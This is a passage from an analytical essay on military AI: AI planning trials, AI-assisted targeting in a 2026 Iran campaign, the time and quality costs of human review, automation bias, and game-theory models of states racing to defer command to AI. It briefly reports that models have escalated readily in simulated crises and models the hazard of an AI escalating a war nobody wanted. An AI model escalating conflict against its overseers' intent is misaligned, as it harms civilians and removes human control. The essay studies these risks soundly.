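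The operators seem to have been impressed. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist who worked on the experiments, told the Dayton Daily News, in *Air Force advances AI tools*, that some would "love to have them tomorrow". She expects the tools to help battle managers consider more options, but not to replace anyone.

### What a viability score leaves out

A viable plan may still be a bad one. DASH-3 measured the share of options that were viable, but a commander carries out only one. Suppose a staff offers three options, each with an independent 48 per cent chance of being viable. The chance that at least one is viable is 1 − 0.52³, or about 86 per cent. The staff still has to recognise which options are viable and, if there are several, choose between them on grounds that the score doesn't measure.

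The enemy's response is one of those grounds. American air doctrine warns planners not to assume the enemy won't react. Its standard example, cited in Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*, is the Allied bombing of Schweinfurt in the Second World War, where factories made most of Germany's ball bearings. The raids did heavy damage, but the Germans drew on stockpiles, bought bearings abroad and redesigned machines to need fewer of them, so production never collapsed. A checker looking only at fuel, routes and bomb loads might well have passed the plan.

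The Air Force has started to address this. Its latest DASH round, in 2026, focused on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, quotes Ohlund's plan to give operators ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. She reports no scores comparing people with software this time. Scoring will get harder as the problems become more realistic, because a problem without a perfect answer has no obvious pass mark.

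The data in DASH-3 were also unusually good. Telling a language model to rely on a clearly defined dataset that people have checked is a well-known way to stop it inventing facts, and Ohlund's team saw it invent none during the round. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models, working without such a dataset, invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions, although newer models may do better.

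Campaign planners rarely have verified data about the enemy. Before an attack on the occupied port in the earlier example, they would have only estimates of how many missiles the garrison held. Some might be months old, and the enemy might have planted others. The War on the Rocks article warns that software could turn incomplete intelligence into elegant plans with flaws that only an experienced planner would catch. Those flaws could become harder to catch as models improve, because a more coherent argument hides a weak assumption better.

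In DASH-3, the briefing also contained the commander's intent, so the purpose of each operation was settled in advance. In a campaign, the purpose is often the hardest thing to decide. Suppose one plan retakes a port in three weeks but wrecks its cranes, while another takes three months and leaves them standing. Both plans could score 100 per cent for viability, but which is better depends on why the government wants the port. If it needs the port so that an ally can survive the winter, only the fast plan is useful. If it wants the port as a bargaining chip, or for trade after the war, the slow plan may be better.

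### Prediction and judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay offer a reason these gaps might matter more as AI improves. *Prediction and Judgment*, their 2022 paper in International Security, treats AI as a technology for prediction, which means using the information one has to fill in information one lacks. A decision also requires data and judgment. By judgment they mean working out what one values, including how bad it would be to lose a bridge, an ally or a thousand civilians, and which of these to risk for the sake of the others.

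Goldfarb and Lindsay base their argument on the economics of complements, which are goods that people use together. When printers become cheap, people buy more of them, and more ink. In the same way, when prediction becomes easier, data and judgment become more valuable. A staff that can forecast the effects of three thousand possible strikes, rather than three, needs a much clearer idea of what it wants in order to choose among them. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore conclude that AI makes people more important in war. They expect automation to work well where data are plentiful and the goal is clear, as in much of logistics. They expect strategy to remain human work because its data are usually poor and its goals disputed.

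If they are right, premise 1 is true of only some parts of planning. A military that deferred to AI on everything would then give up human judgment just as that judgment became more valuable.

However, Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before ChatGPT, and newer models do more than fill in missing information. A language model can weigh the bridge against the ally, recommend which to risk, and give reasons. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the Pentagon reportedly even used AI in the Iran war to evaluate whether attacks on particular targets were legal. Most lawyers would call that a matter of judgment. In his Small Wars Journal essay, Lacey goes much further and expects future models to perform every cognitive task at least as well as people, which would include judgment. AI would then be a substitute for human judgment, and would probably make it less valuable.

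Whether this reply works depends on the kind of judgment. Some judgment is skill, such as sensing that troops are too tired to carry out a plan, and the economics of complements does not rule out software acquiring it. Choosing what a country should fight for is different. A model trained on everything a president ever said might predict very accurately what she would sacrifice for the port. But the prediction would be right or wrong only because she had preferences of her own. If she adopted whatever the model predicted, nobody could say it had got her preferences wrong.

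Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is therefore a much stronger case for having people choose the aims and acceptable losses than for having them do the rest of a staff's work. Even for those choices, it shows only that people have something to contribute, and a busy leader could let a model choose the aims without quite noticing. The model's tendencies would then matter a great deal, and models have sometimes escalated readily in simulated crises, as "When does competition become a race to the bottom?" describes.

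### AI in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. The American part, Operation Epic Fury, made heavy use of the Maven Smart System. Anthropic's model Claude was one part of Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven, evolved* (2026), which corrects press reports that gave Claude the leading role. Maven and Claude suggested targets, ranked them and supplied precise coordinates, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. Senior officials cited in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* said Maven also helped choose the weapons.

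Maven can also draft possible courses of action, a Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, but the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from the war. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that humans would always decide what to shoot and when, and that AI did in seconds work that used to take hours or days, DefenseScoop reported.

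Lacey's figure of 13,000 strikes in 38 days should be 13,000 targets, according to Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, and one target may need several strikes. More than 1,000 of the targets came in the first 24 hours. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. In Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), however, Cooper put the opening attack at nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 attack on Iraq. If American forces managed about half as much in 2003 without Maven, AI can hardly have increased the scale of the attack tenfold. The tenfold figure may instead describe how quickly analysts can now prepare targets.

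Finding targets does not seem to have limited the campaign for long. After the first day the average fell to about 325 a day. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book on Project Maven for the claim that the program can now handle 5,000 targets a day, nearly 15 times the average over the whole 38 days. If that is right, something else limited the forces, perhaps a shortage of munitions, aircraft or targets worth hitting. *Fury from the Skies*, a study from the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), identifies weapons production and stockpile size as major constraints on modern air campaigns. Faster planning does not ease either constraint and may use up the stockpiles sooner.

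Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) adds that the war showed the department needed a better way to plan operations with a 90-day outlook. Quick targeting had evidently not given commanders good longer-term planning.

Speed also did not make the intelligence more up to date. On the first day, a strike killed at least 175 people at a school beside a Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly because of outdated intelligence. Breaking Defense does not blame AI for the mistake and notes that such errors also happened before AI. A faster process can still repeat this kind of error if nobody has time to check when the information was last updated.

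### Did the tempo bring results?

After the ceasefire of 8 April, the White House claimed complete success in *Peace Through Strength* (2026), saying American forces had met their objectives in 38 days. Long War Journal's *How to assess America's 40 days of war against Iran* (2026) found that American forces had degraded Iran's core military capabilities but had not fully achieved some of the stated objectives. In May, Ifri assessed the American and Israeli aims one by one.

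| Aim | Ifri's verdict |
|---|---|
| Change the regime | Failed |
| Dismantle the nuclear programme | Partial success, with 440 kg of highly enriched uranium still hidden |
| Dismantle the ballistic missile force | Partial success |
| Destroy the navy | Substantially achieved |
| Disrupt Iran's allied militias | Failed |
| Reopen the Strait of Hormuz (added during the war) | Not achieved |

The campaign did best at destroying things that American and Israeli forces could find, such as ships, which is what AI targeting is designed for. The campaign was least successful when its goals depended on how Iranians and their allies responded. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son succeeded him and the state's institutions survived.

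According to a Just Security analysis of tempo, the opening attack came faster than Iran could react, but the benefit of speed "rapidly decayed" because the United States had no follow-on operation ready to exploit the confusion. Iran then closed the Strait of Hormuz with mines, small boats and shore-launched missiles, which are cheap and fairly quick to replace. American military leaders had foreseen that Iran might do this, but political decision-makers rejected the idea, so a better planning system would have been little help.

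The war also went on far longer than the campaign. *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz* (Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk, 2026) reported a preliminary peace agreement in June, but American aircraft were striking Iran again by August. In November Trump called the war "effectively over", according to The New Arab's *Is the Iran war really 'effectively over', as Trump says?*. By then the US military had restored Gulf oil shipments for a time, but attacks on ships had reached a record in October and were continuing almost daily.

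Some analysts are more positive, including Lance Gordon, whose argument appears in a Small Wars Journal survey of the debate. He argues that the strikes have indefinitely limited Iran's ability to project military power, much as the United States contained Iraq after 1991 without removing its government. If containment was a worthwhile aim, the campaign achieved more than Ifri's table suggests. But containment that needs repeated strikes is not the quick, decisive victory that premise 2 requires.

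Iran is still an imperfect test of the premise. AI helped with targeting much more than with planning the campaign, and nobody can rerun the war without it to compare the results. Iran was also so much weaker that the United States could gain control of the air with or without Maven, which left little room for AI to change who won the battles. Between two equal forces, a small improvement in planning might decide the outcome. But the war does count against the simpler claim that the side that decides faster wins, since the United States decided far faster and still did not get most of what it wanted.

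### How long would a lead last?

Even a large advantage puts less pressure on rivals if they can find ways around it. Zachary Burdette and six colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, examine that possibility in a report on how AI might affect four contests that run through most wars. Homeland Security Newswire summarises the report in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*.

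They expect large numbers of cheap unmanned systems to become more effective relative to small numbers of expensive ones. AI will make forces easier to find, but militaries can respond with better deception, which AI can help to organise. They think cyber defence may gain more than cyber attack in the long term. They still favour mission command, in which senior commanders set the purpose and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Lacey, by contrast, pictures AI agents running the whole war.

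Burdette and colleagues warn the United States against using AI to reinforce its existing methods in the hope of an "unassailable AI first-mover advantage". They advise it to assume that its adversaries are sophisticated and will adapt. Their assessment is preliminary and doesn't rule out a temporary lead. But it weakens the claim that a state must defer to AI as soon as its rival does, because the state might offset the rival's lead with better hiding, larger numbers or stronger cyber defences while people still make its plans.

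Lacey would answer that adaptation takes time, and that AI will settle the next great war in its opening engagements. A six-month lead matters a great deal in a war that lasts a week. In Iran, the side with the faster targeting killed the supreme leader on the first night, and his successors found their most effective response, closing the strait, after the American lead in speed had already had most of its effect.

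## How much does a military lose by keeping humans in command?

American forces gained their speed advantage over Iran while people, by Cooper's account, still decided what to shoot and when. A rival that watched the war would have good reason to buy a system like Maven, but no obvious reason to stop its generals from questioning the system's output. The argument that it would do so depends on premise 3, that the gain comes only from deferring.

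Not every advocate of military AI accepts that a military loses strength by keeping humans in command. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the careful integration of AI into command "increasingly essential" for military strength, but also says people should keep meaningful control of these systems. It describes maintaining that control as an open-ended problem that no technical fix will settle.

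Keeping humans in command can put a military at a disadvantage because reviewing an AI's plans takes time, and the reviewers may replace a good plan with a worse one.

### The price in time

Suppose an army corps repeats the same cycle throughout a campaign. In this invented example, it takes 2 hours to locate the enemy, 12 to plan, 2 for senior officers to review the plan, and 24 to move the troops. Then the corps acquires an AI planner that cuts planning to a few minutes.

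| Hours spent on | Staff plans | AI plans, officers review | AI plans, nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Planning | 12 | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| Human review | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Movement | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Whole cycle | 40 | About 28 | About 26 |
| Complete cycles in 30 days | 18 | 25 | 27 |

With officers still reviewing every plan, the AI planner saves a corps almost 12 hours, leaving 28. Dropping the review saves only 2 more, about 7 per cent of the 28. The corps therefore gets about six-sevenths of the possible saving without deferring to the AI.

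In a ship's missile defence, again with invented figures, the cycle lasts 40 seconds, and a person spends 30 of them deciding whether to fire. Removing the person shortens the cycle by 75 per cent. The crew also faces a fixed deadline. If the missile arrives 25 seconds after the radar detects it, a crew that waits for a human decision loses the ship every time, whereas a corps that moves two hours late may only find the enemy a little better dug in.

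If human review takes time *h* and the rest of the decision cycle takes *m*, removing the review shortens the cycle by a fraction *h*/(*h* + *m*). The pressure to remove people is strongest where human decisions take up most of the cycle, as in missile defence and some cyber defence. It is much weaker in campaign planning, as long as the pace depends mainly on how quickly ships and fuel can move and how much rest soldiers need.

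Militaries already defer to computers in some tasks that last seconds. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025), Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a US aircraft carrier. The computer sets the aircraft's angle better than they can, and manual correction makes a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, the pilot is to stay "out of the loop" and monitor the launch closely.

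Targeting is slower work, and even before the Iran war, AI had improved it while people still made the decisions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that with Maven, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

The obvious objection is that *m* will shrink. If the corps relied on drones and missiles that were already in position, sensing might take half an hour and movement three and a half hours. With a 2-hour review, the cycle would last 6 hours, and dropping the review would shorten it by a third. As the forces get faster, the generals' review takes up a larger share of the cycle. Lacey describes a war in which *m* is very small, with agents moving forces between regions while battles are still going on.

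Fast and slow operations also affect one another. A missile-defence system that fires at machine speed may use up interceptors reserved in the campaign plan for the attack on a port, so the plan has to change. If an AI planner revises the plan every hour and officers take two hours to review each version, after a day they will have reviewed about half of the 24 versions and will be reading one that is 12 hours old.

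The worst case is the start of a war. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Brown, Gould and Hamilton imagine an AI system that warns of Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land between Belarus and Kaliningrad, and proposes several responses. The commander has only minutes to choose, too little time to verify the attack or consult the contingency plans, and human judgment may become "a procedural step". *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which is mainly about nuclear weapons, notes that speed pushes leaders towards quick, intuitive judgments, and that a country has an incentive to delegate decisions in advance if its leaders fear losing before they can think.

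But a corps can shorten the delay considerably. Its officers need to read only the revisions that change the campaign's aims or risks. They can also work while the troops load and refuel, since a commander can still turn a column around in its second hour on the road. A review that runs entirely alongside the movement adds almost nothing to the cycle. This doesn't work when the first step is irreversible, such as launching a missile, so the time pressure on campaign planners is greatest for decisions that are both urgent and irreversible.

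### The price in quality

Even a short human review could hurt a military if it made the plans worse. To find out whether it does, researchers need to measure people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task. The published DASH-3 scores compare operators alone to software alone, but they don't include operators using software.

The best-known attempt to pool such experiments is now mainly of historical interest. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) took 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of them on older kinds of AI. It measured augmentation, which is the human-AI team's performance minus that of the human alone, and synergy, which is the team's performance minus that of the human alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. It expressed both as Hedges' *g*, which measures the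 gap between two averages in standard deviations, so that 0.2 is conventionally a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

On average, people did considerably better with AI help than without it (augmentation of 0.64), but the team did worse than its better member would have done alone (synergy of −0.23). The team outperformed both members when the human was the better one (synergy of 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

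A group of experiments that used the same design for different tasks shows both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the review, a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine, while people who are bad at it do not.

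Language models have not changed the pattern so far. In October the same three researchers published an update limited to generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covering 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Augmentation was 0.53 and synergy was −0.35. The synergy figure is based on only 171 comparisons, because fewer than a tenth of the total included a test of the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The margins of error for synergy in the two reviews overlap, so the drop from −0.23 to −0.35 is not good evidence that human involvement hurts performance more than it used to.

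These results only partly support premise 3, which is that human control forfeits the gain from AI. If AI does plan better than staffs, a general with the final say will probably make the average plan somewhat worse than the AI's own. But in the hotel experiment, the team kept 14 of the 18 percentage points that separated the AI from unaided people. Across the 2024 experiments in which the AI was better, the team was 0.74 above the human and 0.54 below the AI. These two figures can't strictly be added, because each has its own scale, but they suggest that the teams kept a little more than half of the gain. Premise 2 concerns whether losing the rest would decide a war.

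The tasks were also unlike planning a campaign. In most of those in the 2024 review, people chose from a fixed set of options. When people had to create something, such as a text or an image, synergy was positive (0.19), but the sample was too small to rule out zero. The later review found better results when people and AI did different parts of the job, though again it did not show that dividing the work caused the improvement. A military could divide planning this way, with commanders setting the aims and acceptable losses and the AI planner working out routes and timings. This would avoid the arrangement that did worst in the experiments, in which the AI makes the whole decision and a person then makes it again.

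### The end of the centaurs

Chess shows what could happen to partnerships between humans and AI as AI improves. In 1998, a year after he lost to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov introduced a form of the game in which each player consults a chess program. Players came to call the combination a centaur. Defence researchers have since borrowed the idea. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) offers it as a model for wargamers, planners and commanders.

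For a while, teams of humans and chess engines, known as centaurs, outperformed both humans and engines playing alone. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that centaurs consistently finished first in eight "freestyle" tournaments open to all three between 2005 and 2008, even though engines could already beat the best humans. The centaurs' lead may have been smaller than these results suggest. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* checked the moves against a later engine, Stockfish 4. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choices, but their average error was slightly larger than that of engines playing alone.

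According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the human in centaur chess, where a person plays with the help of engines, had usually decided which engine to follow when two disagreed, but engines had been too strong for that to make sense "for years now". Choosing between programs has become useful again, but another program now does it.

Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, explain that a human partner can go from helping to harming once the machine is far stronger, because the human has fewer and fewer chances to improve its choice but just as many to spoil it. They add that the useful human contribution may move elsewhere instead of disappearing. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, compared the same players in ordinary, centaur and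 engine chess tournaments and found that AI made traditional chess skill obsolete as a competitive advantage. According to Ciancarini and Pareschi's description of the findings, skill in selecting and tuning the engines mattered instead. A military that promotes officers for their skill at planning may therefore not be promoting the best supervisors of an AI planner.

Shoresh and Loewenstein reproduced the decline in a simulation. They paired Maia, a chess program trained to play like a strong human amateur, with Leela, which had learned by playing against itself. When the two programs picked different moves, a "manager" program chose between them. A win counted as 1 and a draw as a half. When the two were similarly strong, Maia averaged 0.40 alone and Leela 0.35, but a manager that had learned which program's move to choose in which positions raised the score to 0.54. As the researchers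 used stronger versions of Leela, the benefit of combining the programs shrank and then vanished.

Maia could still contribute in the most unequal pairs. An "oracle" manager, which could simulate the rest of the game against the actual opponent before choosing between the two engines' moves, got much better results from these pairs than Leela got alone. It rarely chose Maia's move, but those few moves mattered a great deal. A general working with a superior AI planner might likewise be right about a handful of decisions that settle the campaign but, unlike the oracle, could not simulate the rest of the war to find out which ones.

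Some players think humans still have a role even in chess. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* claims that people and engines still research openings together for games played by post or email, where players have days to think. ChessBase was promoting a database of such games, so it had a reason to overstate the human role. Campaign planning is closer to correspondence chess than to faster chess, so officers may remain useful for longer than tournament players did. War also lacks the fixed rules and millions of recorded games that made engines so strong, and its aims, unlike those of chess, have to be chosen.

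### What a reviewer has to achieve

Invented numbers can again illustrate the asymmetry that Ciancarini and Pareschi describe. Suppose 10 of an AI's 100 plans are bad, and human reviewers catch half of the bad plans but also reject one in twenty of the good ones. They stop 5 bad plans and lose 4 or 5 good ones, so the benefit and harm roughly balance if approving a bad plan is as harmful as rejecting a good one. If the AI improves until only 2 plans in 100 are bad, reviewers with the same error rates stop 1 bad plan and lose about 5 good ones.

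However, a staff that rejects a good plan usually carries out a slightly worse one, while a staff that accepts a bad plan might lose an army. In the second case the review is worth having, leaving aside the time it takes, if accepting a bad plan does more than about five times as much damage as rejecting a good one. The experiments on human-AI teams mostly measure average performance, so they provide little evidence about rare disasters. A military could sensibly accept lower average performance to avoid them.

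All of this assumes that reviewers catch some bad plans. They catch fewer if they accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence (automation bias), and they lose more good plans if they reject good advice because it comes from a machine (algorithm aversion). American forces have experienced both. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) cite two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot missile system misidentified friendly aircraft and its crews, used to leaving it on automatic settings, contributed to three deaths. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected that reading and shot the plane down.

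Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, that was said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with a middling background in AI switched most often after AI advice, an estimated 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most.

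In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 young, university-educated civilians from the earlier survey. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Both groups apparently rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but that figure probably overstates their distrust. It seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with them and they had no reason to switch, because the number of cadet trials, 516, is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice.

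Kahn and colleagues take the result as tentative evidence that training can reduce automation bias. This is encouraging, but the test was much easier than work in a real headquarters. The researchers counted only the rounds in which a respondent could check the answer against a printed guide, and no such guide exists for a campaign plan. They also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine's output leaves it out. These may be the most dangerous errors for a staff that starts from a finished AI plan. Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that people catch fewer of a machine's mistakes when it is almost always right, so staff could review a better AI planner's work less carefully.

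The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested. That is reasonable if the claim is true. But in a department whose secretary lists testing among the barriers to AI, an officer may be told that a system was extensively tested when it wasn't.

If the reviewers in the invented corps accept everything, the corps spends 2 hours of each 28-hour cycle on a review that changes nothing in the AI's plans. A rival that has abolished its review is then 7 per cent faster with plans that are no worse, and the corps has no good military reason to keep its own. The pressure in premise 3 is therefore strongest on militaries whose officers have already stopped exercising judgment, perhaps because they no longer do enough planning to know how. "Can doctrine keep human judgment real under time pressure?" examines rules that might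 prevent this. Where officers do catch serious mistakes, abolishing the review would save the same two hours but let those mistakes through.

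## When does competition become a race to the bottom?

A military that stops its officers from reviewing AI plans may gain a few hours in each planning cycle, but it also takes on new risks, some of which fall on its rivals too. A race to the bottom is competition in which each side gives up a safeguard that all would prefer everyone to keep. Here, the safeguard is human judgment in command. Militaries can compete hard over AI without entering such a race. Two states might both buy AI planners and leave their generals free to overrule them, or one might defer to its AI while the other decides that doing the same isn't worth the danger.

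### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis asked why states that only want to be safe so often end up arming against one another. He argued that many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. A state that buys tanks to guard its border could also use them to cross it. Its neighbour can't be sure what the tanks are for, so it buys some of its own, which the first state then takes as a sign of hostility.

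Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, because a state that waits to see what its rival does may lose before it can respond. He argued that it is also worse when preparing to defend looks the same as preparing to attack, because a peaceful state then cannot show that it is peaceful.

Deference to AI is very hard to see from outside. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and a staff's habits are harder still to observe. It is less clear whether AI planning favours the attacker, because Lacey disagrees with Burdette's RAND team about whether a slower state would have time to adapt.

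### Two states and one choice

A small model shows when the dilemma turns into a race. Two states each choose whether to keep human judgment or defer fully to AI. A state that keeps human judgment may still use AI planners, as long as its officers can change the plans. Four quantities describe what is at stake:

- *a* is what a state gains by being the only one to defer.
- *b* is what a state loses if its rival defers and it does not.
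- *e* is the cost that a deferring state brings on itself, for example if an enemy learns to predict its planner.
- *h* is the hazard that each deferring state imposes on both, for example the risk that its AI escalates a crisis into a war nobody wanted.

The table gives the result for one state, counting the situation in which both keep human judgment as 0.

| | Rival keeps human judgment | Rival defers |
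|---|---|---|
| **State keeps human judgment** | 0 | −*b* − *h* |
| **State defers** | *a* − *e* − *h* | −*e* − 2*h* |

If the rival keeps human judgment, deferring changes the state's result from 0 to *a* − *e* − *h*, which is an improvement when *a* is greater than *e* + *h*. If the rival defers, deferring too changes the state's result from −*b* − *h* to −*e* − 2*h*, an improvement when *b* is greater than *e* + *h*. Both comparisons include *e* + *h* because the state itself loses that much by deferring. A selfish state ignores the further *h* that it inflicts on its rival.

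| | *b* greater than *e* + *h* | *b* less than *e* + *h* |
|---|---|---|
| ***a* greater than *e* + *h*** | Prisoner's dilemma: both defer | Chicken: one defers and the other puts up with it |
| ***a* less than *e* + *h*** | Assurance game: both keep human judgment, or both defer | No race: both keep human judgment |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by deferring to AI, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had deferred. This is the purest race to the bottom, and a promise alone won't stop it because each state would gain by breaking it. In chicken, each state would like to be the one that defers, but once its rival has done so, deferring too would add more danger than it removes. In the assurance game, each state prefers to keep human judgment as long as the other does, so a race can start only if a state fears that the other will defer.

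Premise 5, that losing is worse than the risks of deferring, means that *b* is greater than *e* + *h*. This explains why a state would defer after its rival had, but not why any state would defer first. A state would defer first only if *a* were also greater than *e* + *h*, or if it wrongly suspected that its rival had already deferred.

In war, one side's gain is often the other's loss, but *b* is probably larger than *a* because most governments probably fear conquest more than they want to conquer anyone. Defeat can end a government, while victory may bring it only a small gain, such as a port. This difference makes the assurance game a realistic possibility. If *a* and *b* were about equal, only the prisoner's dilemma and the case without a race would be possible.

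### How much suspicion starts a race?

Suppose *e* is 2, *h* is 3, *a* is 4 and *b* is 8, in arbitrary units. Deferring subtracts *e* + *h* = 5 from a state's payoff, which is more than *a* and less than *b*, so this is an assurance game. If one state defers alone, it gets 4 − 2 − 3 = −1 and its rival gets −8 − 3 = −11. If both defer, each gets −2 − 6 = −8.

A state that fully trusts its rival keeps human judgment, because 0 is better than −1. A state that is certain its rival has deferred does the same, because −8 is better than −11. In between, let *p* be the probability that the rival defers. Keeping human judgment then has an expected result of −11*p*, and deferring has one of −1 − 7*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 25 per cent. In general, a state in an assurance game defers once it puts the chance of its rival deferring above

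(*e* + *h* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*).

With these numbers, a state that was 70 per cent sure of its rival's restraint would still defer. The rival can work this out too, so even if it does not want to defer and does not think the other state wants to, it must consider how much the other state suspects it of deferring. Publicity for a programme like Agent Network could raise a foreign government's estimate of the chance that its rival will defer from 20 to 30 per cent, which in this example is enough to leave both states at −8.

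Rendall and colleagues describe a similar danger in the competition to build artificial general intelligence. They doubt that China is racing the United States to build it, and they cite the view that American companies and officials have largely constructed the story of a race. But they add that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. In the assurance game, a false story can lead a state to race by raising its estimate of *p*.

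The threshold varies considerably with the parameter values. If defeat is twice as bad (*b* = 16), the threshold falls from 25 per cent to about 8 per cent. If the hazard *h* rises from 3 to 5, it rises to 75 per cent. If *a* falls from 4 to 2, it rises to 50 per cent, and *a* may well be small in campaign planning, where officers can review plans while the troops are moving. If *a* rises above 5, there is no threshold. The states are then in a prisoner's dilemma, and each defers even if it trusts the other completely.

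A government can also be wrong about which game it is playing. One that assumed *h* was 0 would defer whatever it believed about its rival, because it would weigh its gain of 4 against a loss of only 2. If it accepted that *h* was 3, it would hold back as long as it trusted its rival.

The two states may also face different costs, which could start a race. A leadership that distrusts its generals, as Lim suggests Xi does, might think it loses little by ignoring them. If its *e* were 0, deferring would cost it only 3, less than the gain of 4, so it would defer whatever its rival did. Its rival, with the original numbers, would then defer too, because its *b* of 8 exceeds its cost of 5.

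### What the model leaves out

Real states face this choice repeatedly, which can support restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. If *a* is raised to 6, for example, a lone deferrer gets 1. If the states choose every year, and each would respond to the other's deferring by deferring permanently, a state that defers first gains 1 in the first year and loses 8 in each later year. Only a very impatient government would defer on those terms. But most of the gain from deferring comes in wartime, and the loser of a major war may have no later chance to retaliate.

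Retaliation also depends on a state finding out that its rival has deferred to AI. A state that defers secretly can gain an advantage without provoking a response, which weakens the incentive to hold back. Secrecy also eases the pressure to defer, since a rival that sees no sign of deference has less reason to panic. But the rival can't see real restraint either, so restraint can't reassure it.

The model also treats deference as all or nothing. Partial delegation, with generals keeping control of the aims, could gain much of *a* at little risk, but it could also lead to full deference in small steps. A government might judge each step worth taking even though it would have refused to take them all at once.

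Extra rivals make restraint harder. Suppose a state has three rivals, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of deferring. The chance that at least one will defer is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. If falling behind any one of them would be equally damaging, the state is past the 25 per cent threshold, even though each rival is unlikely to defer.

### Published models of technology races

The best-known formal model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, so caution makes it less likely to win. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's safety level. If the AI is unsafe, the result is a disaster for everyone.

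The result also depends on enmity, or how much each team would mind a rival's safe victory. An enmity of 0 means it wouldn't mind at all, and 1 means it would find the victory as bad as a disaster. With two teams that know each other's skill, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more cautious, the other team would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking. Disaster is therefore most likely when the lead is small and the enmity is high. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.4.

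Armstrong and colleagues assume that somebody will build the AI, so nobody can choose to stay out. In the two-state model of command, however, both sides can keep human judgment indefinitely if they trust each other enough. This makes the military problem easier than the one Armstrong and colleagues describe, at least in the assurance game.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, combines the security dilemma with features of patent races between companies. Hatz (2025) summarises two of its results in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*: closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and investment in safety can increase the total risk by encouraging states to deploy less mature systems sooner.

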